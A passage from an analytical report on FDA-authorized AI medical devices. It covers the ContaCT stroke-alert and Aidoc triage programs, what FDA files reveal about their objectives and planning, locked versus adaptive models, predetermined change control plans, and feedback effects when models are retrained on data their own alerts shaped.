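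The kinds of error differ too. A triage program that misses a bleed leaves the scan in its ordinary place in the queue. If a program outlines a tumour too tightly and no one corrects it, radiotherapy could give part of the tumour too little radiation. A wrong measurement can also be harder to notice than a missing alert, because the number may look plausible.

Enhancement software processes the image before the radiologist or any other program reads it. If it smooths away a small lesion, someone who sees only the processed image cannot tell that anything is missing. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that FDA often authorizes imaging equipment and image-processing software for broadly worded purposes. Makers of devices authorized this way generally do not supply evidence of how they perform on specific clinical tasks, so FDA can clear a CT noise-reduction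 program without data on whether small bleeds stay visible.

*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) puts 57.5 percent of 1,357 listings from the same FDA list under "image and signal interpretation" and only 5.7 percent under measurement. These figures appear to contradict the taxonomy of Singh and colleagues, but the interpretation category includes software that outlines anatomy and AI that reconstructs images, while measurement covers only devices that produce a number or model without a main diagnostic or predictive claim. Careless sorting is an unlikely explanation, because two coders working separately agreed on 96.3 percent of the listings in the study. The taxonomy of Singh and colleagues is more useful for understanding what a device produces, because it separates outlines, cleaner images and diagnoses.

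### Sorting by autonomy

A few studies have sorted devices by how they divide work with clinicians. *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (Lyell et al., 2021) covered 49 devices that the FDA had authorized by February 2020. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) extended this work to 104 devices from May 2021 to April 2023, nearly all of which used images.

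| Level | Who does what | To February 2020 | May 2021 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The clinician confirms or approves the device's information or decision | 47% | 52% |
| Autonomous information | The device supplies information, such as a measurement, for the clinician to use | 24% | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | The device supplies the decision on its own task | 29% | 21% |

The label "autonomous decision" refers only to the device's own task, which for a triage product is deciding whether to flag a scan for earlier reading. Most of the devices that Lyell and colleagues put at this level were triage products, and a radiologist still reads the scan before anyone treats the patient. The 21 percent therefore doesn't measure the share of devices whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case, which is what "autonomous device" means in the other sections.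 The samples are also small enough that chance could explain the fall from 29 to 21 percent between the two columns.

Lyell and colleagues also recorded how far each device went, from presenting data to carrying out an action. Only two of the 49 carried out an action. One captures an ultrasound image automatically when the picture is good enough. The other adjusts an X-ray machine during a procedure to reduce the radiation that the patient and staff receive. Both control equipment directly, but only for imaging. The study classified the devices from their descriptions and indications for use, so the results reflect how makers intended clinicians and devices to divide the work, which may differ from what happens in clinics.

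Surgical robots are another comparison, although not every one on the market uses AI. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* summarises a review of 49 robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, which rated their autonomy on a scale that ends at level 5, full autonomy. Of these robots, 86 percent were at level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon. Six percent, or about three robots, reached level 3, conditional autonomy, and none reached level 4 or 5. Research on AI that acts during robotic surgery was almost entirely preclinical, with no human trials of reinforcement learning.

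FDA's list has no field for autonomy, but the agency is considering the question for devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other new content, and issued a discussion paper on them in August (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes FDA's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the basic approach but wants FDA to refine it. The second measure would separate devices that are equally autonomous. Software that reorders a queue and software that changes a drug dose may both act without human approval, but a mistake in the dose can harm the patient directly.

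### Australia and Europe

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, first published a list of AI-enabled devices in September 2025. Rowe and colleagues found 125 listings on it on 5 January 2026. Radiology accounted for 60.8 percent of these, compared with 76.5 percent of the FDA listings they downloaded the same day. Interpretation was the most common function in both countries. Measurement software made up a larger share of the listings in Australia, at 20.8 percent, as did software for planning or guiding treatment, at 16.8 percent compared with 7.7 percent in the United States.

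These differences are only a rough guide to the two markets. One Australian entry can cover several models of a device, while the FDA lists successive versions separately. The Australian regulator searches for AI terms in product names and statements of purpose and also relies on companies to declare their products, while the FDA searches longer documents. The Australian list has only 125 entries, so a few products can change a percentage noticeably. It also partly covers the same products as the FDA list, with 71 entries matching a product there, 56 of which appeared on the FDA list first.

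The European Union still lacks comparable data, according to Freyer and colleagues. They searched FDA's database, earlier studies and the web for devices intended for intensive care, and found 36 on the market: 21 only in the United States, nine only in the EU and six in both. These devices differ sharply from the general FDA list. Prediction is the largest group, at 36.1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent of the FDA list, and only a quarter of the devices work from images. Most of the others use patient records or physiological signals, such as heart rhythm.

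Two of the 36 are administrative platforms that can connect other AI programs. Platforms like these could combine bounded services in the way that concerns Carlsmith, but a register does not record which programs a hospital has connected.

### How the list comes together

FDA says it finds devices for its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorizations and in device classifications. It warns that the list is not comprehensive, and a device can be missing if neither its summary nor its classification mentions that it uses machine learning. Some of the growth in the counts could also come from companies describing their software as AI more often, or from changes in FDA's search. Singh and colleagues found that only three of the 736 devices used patient records, but many programs that work only from such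 records fall outside the legal definition of a device and so are not listed.

FDA can be late to add a device to the list because it waits for the public summary. The list that Rowe and colleagues downloaded in early January 2026 had 1,357 entries. By October, the list had 1,433 entries with decision dates up to the end of 2025, so FDA had added at least 76 older authorizations. Counts for the most recent half-year are therefore likely to rise.

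The summaries contain more detail, but *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) reports that users can't search them and that the databases hold limited information about each device. Kavishwar and Lotter built a website that uses a language model to extract features from the summaries, so that a hospital can look for devices by clinical need. The website can't recover information that FDA never published, and the agency says the summaries leave out most of what an application may contain.

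These counts don't measure use, because the list has no field for sales, hospitals or patients. A company may have stopped selling an authorized device or never started, while software in a popular scanner may process millions of images under one entry. Imaging-system codes account for 24.7 percent of entries, but they could account for a much larger or smaller share of the AI that patients encounter. The list's six fields also leave out accuracy, recalls and effects on health.

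### Evidence on the six properties

The registers offer some indirect evidence on four of the six properties, starting with broad capability. In the function studies, most authorized uses were narrow, such as outlining an organ or flagging one condition. But a model may be able to do more than its authorized use. A general-purpose language model sold for one small medical task would be listed like any other device. FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices built on such models, but the version of its register that Alshahrani copied in October 2026 had no field for this.

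The type of data a device uses is a clue to whether it could have a model of the world that includes itself and its overseers. In the taxonomy, 84.4 percent of devices use images and 14.5 percent use signals such as heart rhythm. A head scan is a grid of brightness values, with almost no information about the software or the people supervising it. Patient records can contain more, including what clinicians decided and when. A model that has only ever received scans has had little opportunity to learn about its overseers, although a device's input type alone does not show what its model learned in training.

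A device's function and product code indicate whether it returns a measurement, changes an image or helps to guide an instrument, but not what it is connected to. Two triage programs with the same code might differ in whether they can send messages outside the radiology department or write to a patient's record.

The registers have no field for planning either, although the categories help to locate it. Rowe and colleagues put 104 FDA listings under treatment planning and therapeutic support, a group that includes radiotherapy planning, surgical navigation and dose calculators. A radiotherapy program may compare many possible beam settings by the dose each would deliver to the tumour and to healthy tissue. This is planning in a narrow sense, because the program models the patient's anatomy and little else. A dose calculator in the same category may apply a fixed formula without comparing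 options.

The list also has no field for whether a device's parameters change in use. Only two device names on it mention a predetermined change control plan, and such a plan can cover updates by the manufacturer even if the device doesn't learn in the clinic. Registers also don't record what objective, if any, the running software pursues. Two insulin controllers could have identical rows even if one scored predicted blood glucose and the other followed fixed rules. Any public information that distinguishes them would be in the technical descriptions behind the list.

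## How the common devices work, from their authorization files

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* collected 1,227 of FDA's public summaries for AI-enabled devices. The summaries averaged 11.3 pages, and the shortest had three. The summary for the first stroke-alert program is more detailed than most, and it matters more because 85 later clearances have used the same product code.

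### One scan through the stroke-alert program

The company Viz.ai asked FDA in September 2017 to classify a program called ContaCT, and FDA granted the request on 13 February 2018. The product is now called Viz LVO, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that hosts copies of FDA files. LVO stands for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug or pull it out through a catheter, but more brain tissue dies the longer they wait. The decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, cites an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds an average of 4.2 days of healthy life.

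The program works on CT angiograms, which are CT scans taken after an injection of dye that makes open arteries look bright. After a patient with a suspected stroke has this scan, forwarding software at the hospital identifies the scan type from data attached to the images and sends a copy to a server. The original goes to the radiologist as usual.

On the server, the program first checks whether it can use the scan. It rejects incomplete or poor-quality scans, confirms that the dye is visible in the brain, and looks for metal such as an aneurysm clip, which distorts the image. It then removes the skull from the image and aligns the brain to a standard position, a step called registration.

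Next, the program finds the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. Dye does not fill an artery normally beyond a clot, so a short dye-filled stretch may indicate one. This length is the product's score, and the program sends an alert if it is below a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres.

The alert goes to a stroke specialist's phone within seconds, with a link to a compressed preview of the scan. The specialist can scroll through the preview, zoom in and adjust the brightness. The program doesn't show the measured length or a probability, or mark the suspected blockage. Before making any decision about care, the specialist is supposed to open the full images on a diagnostic workstation and talk to the doctor treating the patient.

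The radiologist reads the scan whether or not the program sends an alert. The program sends no stroke alert if it finds nothing suspicious or if it rejects the scan at the quality check, so the absence of an alert can mean that it never analysed the arteries.

### The study behind the grant

Viz.ai tested the program on 300 scans from two US sites. Neuroradiologists judged that about half of the scans showed a blockage, with an extra reader to settle disagreements. The program flagged 87.8 percent of the scans with a blockage (95 percent confidence interval 81.2 to 92.5) and left 89.6 percent of the others unflagged (83.7 to 93.9). The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.91, which is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with a blockage than to a randomly chosen scan without one.

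The study excluded scans with metal artefacts, missing slices, no visible dye or slices thicker than 0.625 millimetres, so these results apply to technically good scans. A hospital that often produces scans like the excluded ones would benefit less from the program than the percentages suggest.

The main claimed benefit was speed. Only 85 of the 300 radiology reports recorded when the radiologist had contacted a specialist, and in 44 of those cases the program had correctly flagged a blockage. In these 44 cases, the radiologist had contacted the specialist 58.7 minutes after the scan on average. The program took 7.3 minutes when Viz.ai ran the same scans through it, and was faster than the radiologist in 42 cases.

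This comparison leaves out the blockages that the program missed, for which it saves no time. It also compares the program running in a test on a server with radiologists working in a hospital, and it measures time only until the alert goes out, which may be some time before a busy specialist looks at it. FDA acknowledged that the choice of cases might bias the average, but considered a difference of 51 minutes too large for bias to explain. That seems reasonable for the time to notification, but trials would be needed to show whether patients get treatment sooner.

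FDA also considered the effect of each kind of error. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the specialist's time. If the program misses a blockage, the patient still gets the ordinary reading, so FDA saw no added risk compared with usual care. This reasoning depends on radiologists reading unflagged scans as promptly and carefully as before. According to the same file, that could fail if alerts delay the reading of other patients' scans or if clinicians treat the program's output as a diagnosis.

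Four years later, FDA had some evidence that this second concern was justified. Information from real-world use suggested that some health care providers might not know what such programs were for, so FDA wrote to them in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). FDA reminded them that a scan the software doesn't flag may still show a blockage, and that a program may not cover every artery in the brain. It also warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

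### The conditions attached to the grant

Every later device of this type has to meet the special controls that FDA wrote for ContaCT and published in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The maker has to describe the algorithm in detail, including its inputs, outputs and limitations. The maker also has to specify the tests in advance and show that the device provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time until a clinician reviews the scan. The tests must include enough scans from each important group, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different equipment, to estimate the device's accuracy for that group. The maker has to explain on the label who should use the device, on which patients, and when it may fail.

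The legal definition of the device type also excludes software that marks a location on the original image or removes a case from the reading queue. It requires ordinary care to remain the default for every case.

None of these controls requires makers to show that patients recover better, or to measure accuracy again once the product is on sale. Makers must still report adverse events, as with any device, but a hospital may not recognize a missed alert as a device problem if the radiologist finds the blockage an hour later.

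### What a flag is worth

About half the scans in the ContaCT study showed a blockage. In most hospitals the share would be much lower, which changes how often a flag is right. If p is the share of scans with the condition, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then:

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 scans. The first column uses the round numbers from the earlier example of bleeds on head scans, and the other two use ContaCT's results.

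| | 90% sensitivity and specificity, 5% with the condition | ContaCT's results, 5% with a blockage | ContaCT's results, 50% with a blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 45 | 44 | 439 |
| False flags | 95 | 99 | 52 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 6 | 61 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 31% | 89% |

With the same accuracy, the program is right in nine out of ten flags in the study but only three out of ten where blockages are rare. A hospital that sent every flagged patient straight to the operating room would send about two patients without a blockage for every one with a blockage. The specialist can usually identify the false alarms by opening the images, which is why FDA could accept so many of them.

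Only the radiologist can catch the cases the program misses. With 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, the program leaves 860 of the 1,000 scans unflagged, of which only five show the condition. A radiologist who reads the unflagged scans would find one case in about 170, which makes it tempting to hurry. The radiologist may also do worse on these five scans than on other positive ones, because a blockage that is faint or in an unusual place can be hard for both people and software to see.

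Later products may do better. Innolitics gives a sensitivity of 98.2 percent for one of them, Methinks CTA Stroke. But readers can't use the files to rank products, because each company tested its software on its own selection of scans.

### Outlines, marks and reconstructed images

Measurement and outlining tools produce drafts for a clinician to edit. Innolitics' *AI-Rad Companion Organs RT* describes a Siemens product that outlines organs on CT or MR images so that radiotherapy can avoid them. A typical network for this task estimates the probability that each voxel, a small cube of the scan, belongs to a particular organ. The software then draws a boundary around the voxels with high probabilities. Trained professionals have to review, edit and accept the outlines in other software before using them for treatment.

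In training, the loss measures how far the program's outline differs from one that an expert drew. A common measure of agreement is the Dice score, where A and B are the sets of voxels inside the two outlines:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If each outline contains 1,000 voxels and they share 900, the score is 0.9. The score would be the same whether the 100 wrong voxels formed a thin layer around the whole organ or a single lump next to the tumour. The lump could matter much more to the patient, which is one reason a good average score doesn't remove the need for review.

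The outlines are an input to treatment planning, and FDA's definition of this product code excludes calculating the radiation dose and optimising the plan. A tool can still expand what it outlines. The Siemens description rules out detecting or outlining lesions, but according to Innolitics, the company also tested outlines of brain metastases for the version that FDA cleared in April 2026.

Detection aids put marks on the image. Alshahrani lists a 2018 De Novo grant for software that detects wrist fractures on X-rays. Nine later clearances have used the same product code. Such software usually scores many regions of the image, discards those below a threshold and marks the rest. The doctor reads the marked X-ray and makes the diagnosis.

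A mark on an image can help a tired doctor notice a thin fracture, but it can also distract the doctor from a second, unmarked fracture or make a harmless line look like a break. Testing the software alone cannot measure these effects, so makers of detection aids often run a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the marks. Viz.ai ran no such study for ContaCT, on the grounds that the program has no diagnostic output beyond the alert.

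AI image reconstruction happens earlier, inside the scanner. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software calculates an image from those measurements. Less radiation is safer for the patient but makes the image noisier. To reduce the noise, engineers can train a network on pairs of noisy and clean images, with a loss such as the average squared difference between the network's output and the clean image. The clinician sees only the finished image and has no flag or score to question.

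Such a network could hide a lesion by averaging. For any noisy patch, the output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean patches that could have produced it. If one in 50 of these contains a small lesion 40 brightness units above its surroundings, the lesion in the average is only 0.8 units above them, which is too little to notice. Averaging dims a lesion less when the measurements show it clearly, so the risk is greatest for small, faint lesions in very noisy scans. Other losses keep more detail, but they can lead a network to add realistic texture that was not in the patient.

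### Eleven findings from one foundation model

In January 2026, FDA cleared a triage product from the Israeli company Aidoc that looks for eleven urgent findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, liver injury and pelvic fracture, on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. The product uses a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. According to FDA's (2026) file, Aidoc trained the model further (fine-tuning) and then locked it. The predicate, an Aidoc program that flags tears in the wall of the aorta, also came from a foundation model.

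Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans, about half of them positive, from a pool of 1,769 scans at six US sites. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0 percent for kidney stones that block urine flow to 99.3 percent for spleen injury, and specificity ranged from 95.7 to 99.3 percent. The AUC was above the target of 0.95 for each finding. The product took an average of 45 seconds to send a notification, compared with 10.7 seconds for the predicate. This difference matters little when the ordinary wait is much longer.

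These percentages are better than ContaCT's, but a program that looks for eleven things has eleven chances to raise a false alarm. If the test results apply to scans that show none of the findings, such a scan has at least a 4.3 percent chance of a false flag, the rate for abscesses alone. The chance would be 26.6 percent, the sum of the eleven rates, if errors for different findings never fell on the same scan, and about 24 percent if the errors were independent. The file gives results only for each finding separately, so we can't tell from it where in this range the product falls.

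Aidoc also tested four other thresholds for each finding. At the strictest ones, the eleven false-flag rates add up to only 3.5 percent, but sensitivity for small bowel obstruction drops from 95.5 to 87.7 percent. Changing the threshold changes which scores the software flags, without any new learning.

The output shown to clinicians has changed little since 2018. They get a flag for each suspected finding and a compressed grey preview captioned "Not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". The preview has no marks on it, but the software chooses which slice of the scan to show, which hints at where to look. The software doesn't remove any case from the queue or move one down, and a clinician still has to read the full scan.

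The foundation model therefore makes the cleared product broader without making it more independent. One clearance covers findings that could otherwise have needed several, and Aidoc's *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* describes a single worklist that combines them with three earlier ones. The product still takes in a CT scan and returns flags and preview slices. The phrase "Clinical AI Reasoning Engine" in its name is not evidence that it reasons about what to do.

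The underlying model may be capable of more. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures FDA breakthrough designation for CT triage tool* reports that the company is developing automatic draft reports with the same foundation model. The January clearance doesn't cover that function, and the file doesn't contain the model's size, a description of its original training data or tests of what else it can do. The evidence on broad capability therefore covers the product much better than the model inside it.

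### Looking for objectives and planning

Engineers optimise part of each of these products. For ContaCT, they trained the algorithm, adjusted the processing steps before and after it, and then chose the best threshold. Aidoc set its default thresholds to balance sensitivity and specificity. In each case, the engineers did this before release and aimed to match radiologists' answers. In use, ContaCT compares a length with 60 millimetres. Its file describes no calculation of whether the alert was correct or the patient recovered.

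Some image software searches for a best answer while it runs. Registration software usually tries different shifts and rotations of an image and keeps the combination that best matches a reference. Some reconstruction methods adjust an image repeatedly until it fits the scanner's measurements. These programs do have an objective, but it covers only how well an image fits. Improving the fit doesn't change the patient, the hospital or the software's own situation, so the program has no use for resources or for staying switched on.

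Planning also needs predictions, and a few image products make them. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* describes Clairity's Allix5, which estimates a patient's risk of future breast cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) covers a newly cleared program that uses brain MRI to help predict whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease within five years. To plan, such a program would have to estimate the patient's future under several treatments and choose between them, whereas with a single risk estimate the doctor makes that comparison.

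The stroke program doesn't compare actions either. It has one rule for sending an alert and doesn't predict what the specialist will do. If the hospital entered the wrong phone number, the program would still flag the same scans, so it fails the causal test of agency. Scanner software that positions the patient or selects the scan settings probably comes closest to choosing an action. It might compare settings by radiation dose and image quality, or it might just look them up in a table. Even if it does compare them, its options are limited to the next scan.

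Memory is a little less clear, because the server that runs ContaCT stores images as well as analysing them. Storage matters for planning only if the software uses one patient's data when it processes another's, and ContaCT's file describes no such step. Aidoc's file calls its algorithm locked. A locked algorithm could still read a saved record, but the inputs described in the file are the images of the current study.

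The files give good reason to think that these image devices have no objective about the state of the world and do not plan how to affect it. The case is strongest for ContaCT, whose last step is simple enough to write down. It is weaker for Aidoc's product, because a large model might learn kinds of computation in its original training that its later task doesn't need. Still, as with the bleed detector, planning would have done little to improve the model's results when Aidoc fine-tuned it on labelled scans.

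### How much a file can prove

FDA's reviewers see more than the public does. The special controls require a detailed description of the algorithm, but FDA removed parts of the ContaCT summary before releasing it. The removed parts include the performance goals for sensitivity and specificity, which the program exceeded.

Many files contain much less about the model. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues examined the documents for 1,016 devices. Only 55.8 percent named a method such as machine learning, deep learning or a convolutional neural network, and those terms cover a wide range of designs. Another 28.6 percent used only basic AI terms, and 15.6 percent gave no detail about the AI at all. For that last group, any conclusion about planning has to be based on the type of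 product and its stated inputs and outputs.

Evidence on performance is also incomplete. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that 53.3 percent of summaries omitted the sample size and 81.6 percent omitted the number of sites. Of the 368 summaries that reported a study design, six described a randomised trial.

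The documents can also contain mistakes. The conclusion of Aidoc's summary describes both the new product and its predicate as tools for incidental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung found on a scan done for another reason. Neither product has that use, and the phrase is probably left over from an earlier submission. This error is harmless because the rest of the document makes the intended use clear.

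Some properties are easier to check on the product itself. A hospital could test whether a program's behaviour stays fixed by submitting the same scans before and after several months of use and comparing the results. Different results would mean that the software or its settings had changed, possibly only through an update from the maker. Identical results would be good evidence against learning in use, but not against planning.

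## What may change after release

When a program's results on the same scans change over time, the maker may have updated it, or the program may have adjusted itself to the scans it processed in between. The program is learning in use only in the second case, which is closer to the self-improving systems Omohundro described.

### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model finishes training before release, while an adaptive model continues training during use. For example, an adaptive bleed detector might use each radiologist's report as a new label and adjust its parameters slightly whenever its estimate differed from the report.

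This could be useful, because a model that never changes can become less accurate over time. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on EU law, attributes this decline to shifts in patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions. Hospitals may not notice it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, points out that FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because such degradation is not a reportable event.

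A single review before release is poorly suited to an adaptive model, whose parameters change with use. After a year, the study that supported authorization would apply to a version the product no longer runs. Two hospitals that bought the same program could have different models, and careless reports at one of them might make its copy worse.

In an intermediate arrangement, the maker collects new data, retrains the model, tests it and ships a new locked version. The product changes over the years even though no installed copy learns. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a range of update frequencies, from devices that the maker updates once a year or less, which are mostly locked, to devices that adapt continuously to new data during use.

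### What the product codes exclude

The largest product code on FDA's list is QIH, for automated radiological image processing software, with 305 entries. Its definition in FDA's *Product Classification* database covers software with "nonadaptive machine learning algorithms" and includes the sentence "Adaptive AI algorithms are not within scope of this product code." FDA's *TPLC* (Total Product Life Cycle) database has almost the same sentence in its definition of QKB, the code for software that processes images for radiotherapy. Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050* counts 46 devices under QKB.

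The second-largest code, LLZ, belongs to the same regulation but does not have the same limit. Its entry in FDA's *Product Classification* database has no definition and does not mention adaptive algorithms. LLZ also includes systems that only display or archive images. *FDA Product Code LLZ* lists 2,283 clearances since 1983. Only 161 of the code's clearances are on the AI list. Those devices may well be locked, but their product code does not show whether they are.

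The wording of codes QIH and QKB is fairly strong evidence that devices under them don't use adaptive algorithms, because a maker that described one in its application would be asking for a code that excludes such algorithms. The exclusion doesn't prevent the maker from retraining the model and releasing a new version.

### Whether FDA has authorized a device that keeps learning

In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee that the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI-enabled devices, according to Healthcare Dive. Her statement covers roughly the first thousand authorizations on FDA's list. The agency has since added about 600, and no public source establishes whether any of them learns continuously. *AEGIS* describes marketed devices in 2026 as "generally locked" after authorization, so there may be exceptions.

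The answer also depends on what counts as adaptive. An insulin controller that adjusts to one patient's needs changes some stored values during use, but it may do so with a fixed formula, without changing any trained model.

### The three parts of a change plan

Since December 2022, US law has let makers significantly change a device without the new submission normally required, if the change follows a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that FDA authorized together with the device. FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the December 2024 version. Both versions divide the plan into the same three parts, as does IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical device regulators from several countries.

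One of FDA's examples is intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model later to reduce false alarms.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. For the monitor, the maker might promise fewer false alarms without lowering sensitivity. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether all hospitals will get the same update, and whether people or software will implement it.

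The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data management:** where new patient records will come from, who will decide the correct answers, and how the maker will keep test data away from the engineers who train the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change and what triggers the work, such as a certain quantity of new data or a drift in the data over time.
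- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and minimum results that the new version must achieve.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, how the maker will tell them about it, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

In the 2024 text, FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If a maker allowed sensitivity to drop by up to one percentage point with each update, it could fall by ten points over ten updates without any version failing the comparison with the previous one. If a new version misses its targets and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change.

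The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first separately and then together. Suppose the maker of the monitor also plans to support a new brand of oxygen sensor. The retrained model might work well with the old sensors, and the old model with the new ones, but using the retrained model with the new sensors might still lead to more missed alarms.

A plan can't give the device a new purpose. To have the monitor predict instability before it begins, the maker would have to make a new submission. In another FDA example, a maker may use a plan to extend a skin-lesion program to more types of camera, but not to turn it into a product for patients. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a company that departs from its authorized plan may be selling an adulterated or misbranded device, which is illegal,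 although the guidance is not binding. It also explains that a competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version before any changes under the plan, until FDA clears a later version in a new submission.

These plans could provide a legal route to an adaptive device. In the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), FDA defines "continuous learning" to cover any device whose software automatically applies changes to its model. The agency is willing to consider plans for such devices, but regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit what automatic updates may do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorized plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

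### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had an authorized plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

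Public information about the 43 plans was incomplete. The team found a list of modifications for 90 percent, a protocol for 83 percent, a plan for notifying users for 74 percent and an impact assessment for 72 percent. The missing parts may exist in the confidential files. Among the plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70 percent used the label or instructions, 33 percent used a notice in the software, and some used both. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could therefore miss that a program has changed.

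Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and think unidentified barriers remain. One possible barrier is that a maker has to know in advance what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this problem with similar plans that the European Commission has proposed for EU device law. Under the current EU rules, an update may require a new assessment, and the article reports that the cost often leads makers to sell an unchanging model.

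### A "self-updating" device

*FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (Yesil Science, 2026) appeared on a health news site on 29 August 2026. The product was apparently MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines structures on scans for radiotherapy teams. GE HealthCare (2026) had announced on 4 June that the product had been cleared with a change plan.

GE HealthCare describes its plan for MIM Contour as "a framework for introducing future model updates and enhancements". This doesn't show that the program updates itself in the clinic, since such a plan can equally cover updates that engineers make by hand. The product type also suggests that the software isn't self-updating. According to FDA records, the agency cleared another of the company's outlining programs, MR Contour DL, under product code QKB, which excludes adaptive algorithms. If MIM Contour has the same code, the exclusion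 applies to it too. The plan itself should specify who starts an update, what data the update uses and what tests it must pass, but the evidence here doesn't establish those details.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Fibresolve is a locked device, and the learning took place between two locked versions, under an authorized plan that people had written beforehand. The developers retrained the model and tested it on separate data, with no patient in both sets. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. Before release, the developers also had to check that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

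### Learning from records that the alerts have changed

Even when people control the retraining, a model can affect what its successor learns. For example, a hospital model might use symptoms and test results to identify 100 patients at high risk of deteriorating. Without extra treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate. The model alerts their doctors, who treat them early and prevent 20 of those cases. The hospital's records now show that 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated. If the maker retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new version will learn that similar patients have a 20 percent risk, when their risk without extra treatment is 40 percent.

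If the program sends an alert only when its estimate is above 30 percent, the new version will send none for the next 100 patients like these. Unless their doctors notice the danger themselves, 40 of the patients will deteriorate. Retraining again on those records would bring the estimate back to 40 percent, and the alerts would resume.

Ordinary tests could miss the problem. If the maker tests both versions on other records from the period when the old alerts were in use, the new version predicts 20 cases in every 100 such patients, which matches the records, while the original predicts 40. The new version would look more accurate, although it is the one that will leave patients without an alert.

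The maker could avoid this by recording who received an alert and what treatment followed, and then estimating the risk without treatment. If it knew that early treatment prevents half of all cases, it could divide the observed 20 percent by 0.5 to recover the original 40 percent. But the effect of treatment is hard to measure, partly because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. FDA's 2024 guidance includes a question about how makers will keep their data relevant as clinical practice changes. Reviewers could use it to ask about the effects of the alerts.

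Image-reading software is less exposed to this. An alert about a bleed comes after the scan, so it can't change whether there is blood in the image. It could still affect the label if it makes a radiologist more likely to report a bleed and the maker then trains on that report. The risk is larger for software that predicts what will happen to patients. Such devices are rare on FDA's list but common in intensive care, and hospitals also use prediction software that FDA doesn't review.

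### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining then chooses the parameters that have the lowest average loss on the data produced under the last model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θₜ)

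A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss changes smoothly, the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The last condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, β measures the smoothness of the loss, and γ measures how steeply the bowl curves.

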